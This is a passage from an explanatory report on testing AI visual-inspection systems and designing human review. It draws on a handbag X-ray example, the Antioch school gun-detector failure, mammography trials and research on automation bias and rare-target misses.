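|---|---|---|---|---|
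| Fray | 32 | 2 | 19 | 11 |
| Crack | 57 | 6 | 39 | 12 |
| Break | 85 | 11 | 61 | 13 |
| Uneven surface | 103 | 18 | 67 | 18 |
| Blowhole | 115 | 13 | 81 | 21 |
| No defect | 952 | 103 | 661 | 188 |

The table took little effort, and it shows at once that nobody could say how well an AI recognises fraying in bright light.

AIST made extra images by rotating, flipping and changing the brightness of the originals, which turned 32 pictures of fraying into 160. This may help training, but it adds no new tiles to a test. Some originals were already near-copies, such as six of the blowhole photographs, which showed the same object at different brightnesses. After the enlarged collection was split, the training data still had no images of fraying in bright light, while the test data had four.

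The trial required the AI to recognise at least 70% of each type. When half of the images were used for training, it recognised 62.5% of cracks and 50% of frays. When 70% were used, it met the requirement for every type and recognised 100% of frays. AIST concludes that more data improved the results. This is plausible, but the result for frays is weak evidence for it, because the percentages imply that the first test had two images of fraying and the second had five. An AI that recognised only 55% of frays would get all five right about one time in 20.

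The pass for every defect type also hid how many defective tiles the AI missed altogether. The percentages imply that it labelled 12 of the 81 defective tiles in the second test as having no defect, so it would have let about 15% of them through. Noticing a defect matters more to a factory than naming the right type, so a condition table should count the defective items labelled as having no defect.

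In another experiment, AIST trained one AI on the original mix of types and another on equal numbers of each. The second AI had a lower overall accuracy, 55% rather than 70%, but recognised more of the defects. Its overall accuracy was lower because most test images were of good tiles, and it misjudged more of those. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have rejected the AI that was better at finding defects.

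The table soon empties as conditions multiply. AIST divided three image properties, such as brightness and contrast, into ten bands each:

| Conditions taken together | Combinations | Combinations with no images |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 3 |
| Two | 300 | 170 |
| Three | 1,000 | 895 |

A larger collection can still have too few images of some conditions to measure accuracy reliably. AIST also sorted a public set of 100,000 driving images by pairs of conditions drawn from road type, weather and time of day. It wanted at least 100 images of each pair before trusting an accuracy figure, but 24 of the 63 pairs had fewer, including foggy residential streets, with 27.

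AIST uses "unsound" both for combinations that have no images and for combinations that can't occur, such as a nearly black image with strong contrast. J should keep the two separate. J can remove impossible combinations from the list, but K needs to know which possible ones are untested because they have no images.

### Search for groups nobody listed

A condition table contains only the factors somebody thought of. Slice discovery looks for weak groups, or slices, without such a list. A neural network turns each image into a row of numbers before it gives a score, and images in which it detects similar features have similar rows. The software groups test images with similar rows and similar errors, then ranks the groups by error rate. A person looks through the worst groups and tries to identify what their images have in common. For J, that might be a particular magnetic clasp.

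The method finds real weaknesses but misses many. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested it on 1,235 known weak groups in photographs, medical images and other data. Their system correctly identified 36%, compared with 24% for earlier methods. Newer image models may do better, but finding no weaknesses this way does little to show that there are none.

J would also have few errors to group. An AI that finds 98% of 400 planted objects misses only eight, and eight images are rarely enough to show a pattern. J can also include objects that the AI found with a score barely above the threshold, since these are probably the ones it would miss next.

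Another approach is to look for unusual images instead of errors. In its trial, AIST measured how far each image's row of numbers lay from those of training images with the same label, relative to its distance from those with a different label. The AI may misclassify images with high values. AIST then deleted the most unusual images from the training data and retrained the AI, which withstood slightly larger disturbances (about 3.5% larger on one measure) before its classification changed. Deleting these images is risky for such a small gain, because they may be the AI's only examples of a hard condition, so J would do better to collect more like them.

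If J searches through many groups, some will also look bad by luck. If J examines 100 separate groups of ten objects and the true detection rate is 98% in all of them, one or two groups will probably have a measured rate of 80% or less. J should plant new objects in the suspected condition before concluding that detection is poor there.

### The cafeteria camera at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025 a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a fellow student and then himself. The school's AI gun-detection system, made by Omnilert, raised no alarm before the shooting. According to Gizmodo, the school district had signed a two-year, $1 million contract for the system in 2023.

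Omnilert's software examines video from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Alerts above a threshold go to Omnilert's staff, who check them before passing them to the school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The staff therefore had nothing to check when the software raised no alert.

The district and the company gave slightly different explanations for the failure. The district told WPLN News that the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert said that the school ran the software on about a quarter of its cameras, and that the only one of these in the cafeteria pointed elsewhere in the room. The company also believed that the shooter had hidden the gun until the shooting. The cafeteria camera later triggered an alert when police officers drew their weapons. According to CNN, the company's chief executive insisted that the system had not misidentified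 the gun, because no camera running the software could see it.

Distance and camera direction need different tests. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 90-degree view, an 18 cm pistol covers about 35 pixels at 5 metres but only about 9 at 20 metres. A developer could plot detection against distance, in a curve like J's, and say where it becomes unreliable. If the camera pointed the wrong way, no test on images of guns would have found the problem, because there was no gun in the image. Somebody would have had to walk through the school with a replica, as NPL's volunteers walked past the police cameras, and count the places where the system raised no alert.

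If guns were equally likely to appear in front of each of the school's cameras, software that monitored a quarter of the cameras would detect at most a quarter of the guns. A test at Antioch should therefore have measured the detection rate for the whole building, with the AI's rate on clear images as only one part of it.

A survivor has sued Omnilert. Futurism's *Under the Radar* reports that he alleges the company knew, or should have known, about significant limits on what the system could detect. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, these limits include camera placement, lighting and how near the weapon is, which could all easily be listed in a condition table. The district has since put the software on more cameras and added a second detection system.

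### What the list cannot show

Even a long list of known weak conditions can't prove that there are no others. An AI could miss every object in a condition that accounts for 2% of contaminated bags and still find 98% overall.

Suppose 1% of the contaminated bags on the example line have an unlisted condition, such as a blade inside a folded strap, and the AI misses half of these. The line receives one such bag every two years, and the AI misses one every four years, which is about as long as K ran its system before the accident. If J tests 149 contaminated bags chosen at random, there is a 22% chance that none has a blade in a strap and a 47% chance that the strap causes no misses.

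More random testing is an inefficient way to find something this rare. J will probably learn more by asking K's inspectors, and other people who had no part in building the AI, to hide metal where they think the AI will miss it. The list of weak conditions should also show which conditions J tested, with how many objects, and which ones J thought of but didn't test. K can then treat an unfamiliar bag as untested, even if it matches none of the known weak conditions.

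## Decide which cases a person must judge

J's tests have produced a list of conditions in which the AI detects poorly, and K's inspectors have time to look at only some of the bags. METI's discussion of case 5 contains two rules for choosing which cases a person judges, though METI doesn't say how J should choose. K used the first, which sends people only the images the AI is unsure about and so lets through items the AI confidently misses. The second is "human involvement centered on areas where the AI's detection precision is lower", which would include bags with bulky buckles.

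There are five common ways to choose the bags, and each lets something through:

| Rule | What a person checks | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Every bag the AI passes | Only the reviewer's own misses, but the AI then saves little time |
| Uncertain scores | Bags that score between two thresholds | Metal that the AI scores as clearly clean |
| Weak conditions | Every bag in a condition where detection is known to be poor | Metal in conditions nobody has listed |
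| Severity | Every bag in which a miss could do serious harm | Metal in all the other bags |
| Random sample | A small random share of the passed bags | Almost every individual miss |

### What a person's time is worth

C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to answer. With this reject option, as engineers call it, the machine leaves the character to a person. In the simplest case, every error costs the same and the person is always right. The machine should then hand over a character whenever the probability of misreading it exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs ¥20 and an error costs ¥1,000, the cut-off is 2%.

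On an inspection line a miss costs far more than a false alarm, and people make mistakes too, so the sum needs a few more terms. Once the AI has scored a bag, K can pass it, have someone look at the image, or open the bag. Suppose that a miss costs ¥1 million. Looking at an image takes 30 seconds, costs ¥20 and finds 80% of the metal. Opening a bag takes two minutes, costs ¥80 and finds all of it. If p is the chance that the bag contains metal, the average costs are:

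| Action | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Pass the bag | p × ¥1,000,000 |
| Look at the image | ¥20 + 0.2 × p × ¥1,000,000 |
| Open the bag | ¥80 |

Passing a bag costs the same as having a person look at its image when p × ¥800,000 equals ¥20, so p is 1 in 40,000. Looking at the image costs the same as opening the bag when p × ¥200,000 equals ¥60, so p is about 1 in 3,300. K should pass bags with p below 1 in 40,000, open those above 1 in 3,300, and have a person look at the images of the rest.

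The gap between the thresholds depends heavily on how much of the metal the reviewers find. If they found only 25% of it, both thresholds would be 1 in 12,500, and K would do better to open a doubtful bag than to have anyone look at its image.

### Turning scores into chances

Chow's rule uses probabilities, but the AI's scores aren't necessarily accurate probabilities. A model is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 20% of the bags it scores at 0.2 contain metal. J can check this by grouping test bags with similar scores and counting the contaminated ones in each group. A common way to correct poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on separate data, before converting them to scores. This keeps the bags in the same order, so a bag with a hidden blade that scored below some clean bags will still score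 below them.

The base rate also matters. Suppose J calibrated the scores on a set in which half the bags contained metal. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a bag contains metal. On the example line, clean bags outnumber contaminated ones by 1,999 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 1,999, or a chance of about 1 in 220. By the same conversion, K's two thresholds correspond to scores of about 0.05 and 0.37. A developer who sent people the bags with scores around 0.5, because those scores look the most uncertain, would set the whole band too high.

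The lowest scores are almost impossible to check directly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 40,000 low-scoring bags contain metal, K would have to open about 120,000 of them and find no metal. J has to rely instead on planted objects and on its estimate of how often such objects occur.

Good calibration overall can also hide a bad error in one group. The AI on the example line misses one contaminated bag a year among the roughly 97,000 it passes. Suppose almost all of these misses occur in the 10,000 bags with a dense component, such as a thick buckle or a metal frame. Each passed bag in that group then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being contaminated, while the chance for the others is close to zero. A model that gave every passed bag a 1 in 97,000 chance would be perfectly calibrated on average, but it would understate the risk for bags with a dense component by a factor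 of about ten.

### How many images to review

J can also sort the passed bags by score and calculate how many misses remain as people review more of them, starting with the most suspicious. Researchers plot this as a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of cases that the AI decides alone. For the example line, with reviewers who find 80% of the metal, some points on the curve are:

| Share of all bags reviewed | Hours a year | Misses left a year, if missed bags score just below the flagging threshold | Misses left a year, if missed bags score like clean ones |
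|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 17 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 8% | 67 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| 17% | 142 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 97% (every passed bag) | 808 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The third column uses the same bell curves as before, with about 8% of the bags falling between K's two cost thresholds. Reviewing those bags takes 67 hours a year and prevents two misses every three years. In the last column the missed objects are confident misses, and the same amount of review prevents one miss in about 15 years.

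K's experience would look much the same in both cases for a long time. Reviewers would regularly see doubtful images and occasionally find metal, while the blades behind buckles went to the customer.

J should therefore plot a separate curve for each weak condition. If most of the test objects lie in the open, a single curve will resemble the third column even when the results for hidden objects resemble the last column. The separate curves will be rough because J has so few misses to plot.

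### Conformal methods

Conformal methods set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose J scans 149 contaminated bags that the model has never seen and takes the third-lowest score as the threshold. K passes only the bags that score below it, and the rest go to a person. If a new contaminated bag comes from the same source as the 149, it is equally likely to take any of the 150 places in the combined ranking. K passes it only if it takes one of the lowest three places, so the chance that K passes it is 3 in 150, or 2%.

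That 2% is an average over all the sets of 149 bags that J might have scanned. For any one set, there is about a 43% chance that the true rate is higher than 2%. Using the lowest score instead of the third-lowest cuts that chance to about 5%, by the same arithmetic as the 149-bag test that allows no misses.

The guarantee holds only while new bags resemble the old ones. If metal lies behind components more often on the line than in J's 149 bags, the 2% limit no longer applies, and K can't learn this from the calculation. J can set a separate threshold for bags with dense components, which takes at least 49 contaminated examples of such bags for a 2% limit. If bags with hidden blades score like clean ones, that threshold will be so low that people have to review most of the group. This is a lot of work, but J will then know that the score is no use for those bags.

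### Learning to defer

Chow's rule, as used here, assumes that a reviewer finds the same share of metal in every bag. In practice, an inspector may be good at blades and poor at needles. Learning to defer takes this into account by training part of the model to predict, for each image, whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right. Suppose only one of them will judge each bag:

| Object | AI finds | Inspector finds | Better judge |
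|---|---|---|---|
| Blade behind a buckle | 75% | 85% | Inspector |
| Needle in a seam | 70% | 50% | AI |

A rule based on uncertainty might send both to the inspector, who would miss more of the needles than the AI. If K can have the AI and the inspector both check the needles, the inspector still helps. Together they would miss only 15% if their errors were independent.

The main difficulty is that J needs inspectors' verdicts on many images with metal, and an inspector who misses 20 of every 100 objects gives the model only those 20 mistakes to learn from. The verdicts also go out of date when staff change. Since this part of the model learns from old images too, it could be as confidently wrong about a new buckle as the detector is. For a line like K's, a written list of weak conditions is probably a better use of effort.

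### Ten thousand bags with a dense component

To apply such a list, K needs a way to pick out the bags without relying on the AI's score. L's order list shows which models have a metal frame, and simple software can find images with a large patch where hardly any of the beam gets through.

If reviewers find 80% of what the AI misses in the 10,000 bags with a dense component, reviewing them all prevents about 0.8 of the one expected miss a year, or four misses in five years. The costs support this, because a chance of 1 in 10,000 lies between K's two thresholds. K's options compare as follows, if the missed bags score like clean ones:

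| Measure | Extra work or cost a year | Misses left a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.0 |
| Look at every passed image | 808 hours | 0.2 |
| Look at the 8% that score just below the flagging threshold | 67 hours | 0.93 |
| Look at every image with a dense component | 83 hours | 0.2 |
| Look at a random 1% of passed images | 8 hours | 0.99 |
| Fit a second X-ray view for all bags | ¥3 million | 0.5 |
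| Turn the bags with a dense component on their side and X-ray them again | 42 hours | 0.5 |

The last two rows use J's trial, in which a second view raised the detection rate from 98% to 99%. The last row also assumes that turning a bag and sending it through again takes 15 seconds. Reviewing the images with dense components costs about ¥250,000 per miss prevented, and the extra pass costs about ¥200,000. The built-in second view costs ¥6 million per miss prevented, mostly because it takes a second picture of 90,000 bags that don't need one.

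The choice between the two cheap measures depends on why the AI misses the metal. If the object is visible in the image but unlike anything in the training data, a person may well recognise it. If the buckle has absorbed nearly all the rays, the person has no more information than the AI, and only a second angle or a different sensor will help. A magnetic detector would find a steel blade behind a brass buckle, but a steel buckle would set it off every time. K could also use both measures, which would leave 0.1 misses a year if their failures were independent.

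The results depend on how good the list is. If only half of the misses occur in bags with dense components, the 83 hours prevent 0.4 misses a year instead of 0.8. K should also review every bag of a new model until J has tested it.

### Severe harm and random checks

A rule based on severity selects bags by the cost of a miss instead of its probability. Suppose 5,000 of the bags are children's rucksacks, and L puts the cost of missing a blade in one of them at ¥10 million. Reviewing a rucksack's image is then worthwhile if the chance of a missed blade is above 1 in 400,000, and the average for passed bags is well above that, at 1 in 97,000. Reviewing all the rucksacks takes 42 hours a year. If misses are spread evenly over all the bags, this prevents about one miss every 25 years, at a cost of ¥2.5 million. That is worthwhile at L's valuation, but it doesn't prevent any misses in the other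 95,000 bags, where a blade could still badly injure an adult.

Random checks hardly ever catch an individual miss. If K looks at 1% of the passed images, it will catch one of the example line's misses about every 125 years. Random checks are much better at revealing a failure that happens often. Suppose a faulty sewing machine leaves a needle in one of every 50 bags, and the AI passes all of those bags. If K checks 20 random images a day, which takes ten minutes, it will find a needle in about three days on average.

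K should also look at the checked results together, sorted by bag model and shift. The consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example from medicine manufacturing in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A company's AI proposed a risk level for each production problem, and the quality team approved every one. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of results by site, they found that the AI had rated every problem at one site, a packaging plant, as medium or low risk. The AI had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile", which the packaging plant didn't use. Some problems should have been rated high risk, but each rating had looked plausible to the person approving it.

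### Automatic warnings on steel

How well a machine can identify its own mistakes is partly an experimental question. For Wiggerthale and Reich (2025), in *Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems*, the test material was a public set of 1,800 photographs of hot-rolled steel with six types of defect. They trained two neural networks of different designs, each on a different half of the training images, and had the system call for a person in three situations:

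- Either network was uncertain. They measured this by running the same image repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and seeing how much the answers varied.
- The two networks disagreed.
- The image was darker or brighter than a limit set for the predicted type of defect.

Wiggerthale and Reich tried the uncertainty and disagreement warnings on 144 images, and the warnings flagged 22, or 15%. At that rate, a person on the example line would review 15,000 images a year, which would take 125 hours. They then looked at heat maps of what the networks had relied on in the other images and found 13 more in which the networks had not focused on the defect. Many of the suspect images had uneven lighting. Retraining with artificially uneven lighting raised one network's accuracy to 98.8% but did not improve the other's.

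In the final test, the combined system was right on 98.65% of images, and the warnings caught every error. This is encouraging but weak evidence. At that error rate, 144 images would contain only about two errors. The brightness limits also came from the test images. Wiggerthale and Reich don't report how many correct images the final system sent to a person, which matters because a system that sent every image to a person would also catch every error.

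Every photograph also showed a defect, and the networks only had to name its type. They therefore couldn't make the error in this test that matters most to K, which is passing a defective item as clean.

About a quarter of one network's wrong answers came with almost no measured uncertainty, which supports the worry about confident misses. No reasonable uncertainty threshold would have caught those errors, so the system needed the other warnings.

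### Mammograms that one or two people read

The largest trials of review rules come from breast screening, where two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

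Finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial had randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two methods:

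| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. That range excludes an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's aim. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of that help from that of the rule for assigning readers.

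The rule has the same weakness as K's. The study of different AI versions looked at past mammograms from Norway's screening programme. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%. The update therefore helped mainly with cancers that people were already finding. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader, though some were probably not yet visible, so no reader could have found them.

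Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI used two thresholds to label 56.7% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest unlabelled. Two radiologists still read every examination. If a radiologist using the AI judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, an alert prompted them to look again and showed them where.

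Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women for more tests when they used it. The study wasn't randomised, since radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some preferred to use the AI for examinations it had tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for this in their analysis.

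In the group read with AI, the alerts led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. The AI had confidently missed those 20, and the women were diagnosed only because people still read the images. There were probably more missed cancers, but the study had not yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers. Radiologists also spent a median of only 16 seconds on each tagged examination, instead of 30.

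Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. A health service could reasonably find that attractive, because the alerts help find far more cancers than would be missed among the tagged examinations. But neither study tested a system in which the AI clears a woman on its own, as K's AI clears most bags.

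### How official rules define the person's part

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes is stricter than METI about what counts as human involvement. In its grid of risk levels, the council does not count an arrangement like K's, where people see only the doubtful images. Even if a person confirms every result, an AI whose mistakes could cause an injury needing treatment still requires a full safety assessment. The council wrote these rules for refineries, and they would be harsh for a handbag line, but they are a useful caution against assuming that adding a reviewer makes a weak AI safe.

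European regulators are drafting rules for AI in medicine manufacturing that treat human review partly as a substitute for testing. PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, and the European Commission released the draft, *Annex 22*, for consultation in July 2025. Pharmaceutical Online reports that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments, that the text was still a draft on 4 November 2026, and that the European Medicines Agency expected a final version by the end of the year.

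The draft covers models that sort products into "accept" and "reject". If the manufacturer has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the decision with the model's help, it must describe that person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency as for any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, the person may have to review every output. The draft also suggests an "undecided" result when the model's confidence is very low. This rule also relies on uncertainty, so it wouldn't catch a confident miss. A separate requirement to monitor whether incoming data still fit the model's intended use might catch one caused by a new kind of product.

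| | What people look at | What the AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| **METI's case 5** | Images the AI is unsure about | All clear passes |
| **Liaison Council, with credit for a person** | Every result | Nothing |
| **PIC/S draft, with reduced testing** | Up to every output, depending on risk | Whatever the procedure leaves to it |
| **MASAI** | Every mammogram | Whether one or two people read it |
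| **PRAIM** | Every mammogram, twice | Which ones to tag or raise an alert about |

The draft could also affect how developers measure uncertainty. It bars models from critical uses if the same input might give different outputs. This could rule out the steel system's method of switching off random parts of a network, unless the developer fixes the random choices in advance. The restriction may change. EMA held a workshop on the annex on 30 June and 1 July 2026, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the draft's exclusion of generative and other probabilistic AI.

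K would be worse off doing more review and less testing. Reviewing every passed image takes 808 hours a year for as long as the line runs, while testing each version of the AI by planting metal in 149 bags takes about 12 hours. K would also have to test the reviewers, because the 80% used in these calculations is an assumption that has not yet been measured.

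## Check that human review catches the errors

K's review of images with dense components is worth its 83 hours a year if the reviewers find 80% of the metal that the AI misses. An 80% detection rate is about the industry average for inspectors who do the whole job themselves. But the AI takes out nearly all the metal before K's reviewers start, so only about one of the 10,000 images they look at in a year will show a bag with metal inside.

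### Rare objects are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the first study of the effect, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

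Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work. The sitting differed from normal work in other ways, but lack of effort probably doesn't explain the extra misses, since people would presumably try harder with what they took to be real patients.

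*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changes. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. The average increase in the evidence people wanted was large, but small studies tended to report the largest increases, so the true effect may be smaller.

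People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image. This may help explain the mammogram results. False alarms fell from 27% to 20% in normal work. Under the bell-curve assumption, a stricter threshold alone would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. With only 50 clean cases, though, chance could account for much of the difference between 17% and 30%.

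K's metal is far rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. The closest evidence is Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Trained inspectors may do better, because players have little to lose, but K's metal is even rarer than those items, appearing in only 0.01% of the images its reviewers see.

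If K's reviewers also found 27%, their 83 hours would prevent about one miss every four years instead of four in five years. At the costs used earlier, opening all 10,000 bags would then be better. It would take 333 hours and cost ¥800,000 a year, but it would prevent the one expected miss, which costs ¥1 million.

A test in which up to half of the items are defective, like the one in the guidance that Zanon Diaz and colleagues cite, hides this problem. It suits a machine with a fixed threshold, but a human reviewer could do much better in the test than on the production line.

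### People follow a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

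| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were staged, and few hospitals would buy an AI that was wrong on 12 cases in 40. The experiment is still good evidence that a wrong suggestion can lead a trained person to misread a case they would otherwise have read correctly.

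A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how false alarms affect people reading brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers didn't change their ratings, though each group gave only 30 ratings under each condition. Warning people may not be enough, since according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

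Airport screeners did better in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), which gave professional screeners a simulated bomb detector and analysed the results of 99 of them. Only 48 of the detector's 80 alarms were correct, and the screeners could usually tell which ones. Perhaps the frequent errors kept them alert. K's reviewers will not see frequent errors, because the AI's verdict of "clean" is wrong for only one of the 10,000 images they see each year.

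Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 screeners. When only 30% of the alarms were correct, the screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. On the example line, fewer than 2% of the AI's flags are correct. K should therefore have its staff open every flagged bag rather than let them dismiss a flag after looking at the image.

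### Skill fades without practice

Before K had the AI, its inspectors had a chance to see all 50 contaminated bags a year. Reviewers who see one a year get almost no practice at recognising metal, and they may have to take over the whole inspection if the AI breaks down.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out growths. They compared examinations done without the AI, before and after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

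The drop is worrying because these doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But nobody assigned the two periods at random, so the patients or the workload may have changed as well. The study also covered only a few months and can't show whether the skill would return with practice. K can check for a similar loss by having its inspectors examine the same kind of test set each year without the AI.

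### Arrange the reviewer's work

Some of K's choices about the review have much better evidence behind them than others.

The experiments on wrong suggestions are a good reason to hide the word "clean" until the reviewer has decided, though they didn't directly compare showing the AI's answer before and after the decision. In the German mammography study, radiologists spent about half as long on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. K loses nothing by hiding the verdict, because the AI has found no object to point out. K can still tell the reviewer that the image is up for review because of a thick buckle, which shows them where to look without suggesting an answer.

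A box around a suspicious object in the image helps screeners if it is in the right place. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, some boxes marked harmless things as possible bombs while a knife lay elsewhere in the bag. The share of knives that screeners found was about eight percentage points lower than when false alarms appeared only on harmless bags. Detection of guns, which are easier to see, fell less. When the AI flags a bag, K's staff should therefore search the whole bag.

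An AI that explains its verdict in fluent sentences might make people trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no direct test of it. K should at least give reviewers the full-resolution image and let them adjust the contrast, because no explanation can replace detail the software has thrown away.

Many airports give screeners 15 seconds an image, and European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. K's 10,000 images come to about 40 a working day, or one 20-minute session at 30 seconds each. There is little evidence that more time per image would solve the problem of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between tasks with and without time limits.

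METI asks K to staff the review with experienced people. The medical experiments support this as a protection against wrong suggestions. But experience doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect, so a veteran inspector who sees one piece of metal a year still needs help.

None of these experiments tested giving reviewers the authority to stop the line, but the case for it is strong. A reviewer who has to find a supervisor before holding a bag, or whose bonus depends on output, has a reason to let doubtful images through. K should allow any reviewer to hold a bag without permission and shouldn't penalise false alarms made in good faith.

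### Remedies for rarity

Psychologists have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. The results below come mainly from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Show people which parts of the image they haven't looked at | No more thorough search |
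| Make people wait before they answer | The effect remained |
| Record people on video | Better detection overall, but the effect remained |
| Have two people search | Mixed results |
| Ask which object looks most like the target | The effect disappeared, but people pick something in every clean image |
| Insert a burst of frequent targets, with feedback | Fewer misses, with more false alarms in one study |
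| Scatter planted targets through the work, with feedback | Fewer misses, but only for the kinds of target planted |

A burst of frequent targets has also helped newly trained airport screeners. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes a test with five sets of images, of which only the fourth contained many banned objects. The screeners' detection improved in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

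Planted targets are easier to fit into a working day. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, planting raised the detection rate for real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another, students searched for two letters, and planting only one of them did not improve detection of the other. If K plants only blades, its reviewers may get no better at finding needles. Students searching for letters are also very different from inspectors searching handbags. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

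Caruso and colleagues found a stronger low-prevalence effect in experiments where people learned after every item whether they were right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. K should therefore tell reviewers when an image was planted and whether they caught it, and send no message after ordinary clean images.

### What planted images can measure

Airports already plant images this way. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. K can do the same with the multiplication method that J uses to make training images. Two planted images a week would make up about 1% of the images its reviewers see and take less than an hour a year.

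Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Screeners who found more planted items also found more real ones when testers tried to smuggle them through. But screeners found a higher share of the planted items than of the smuggled ones, of which they found 79% on average. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may recognise ones they have seen before. K should replace its images regularly and sometimes hide real metal in a bag with a dense component.

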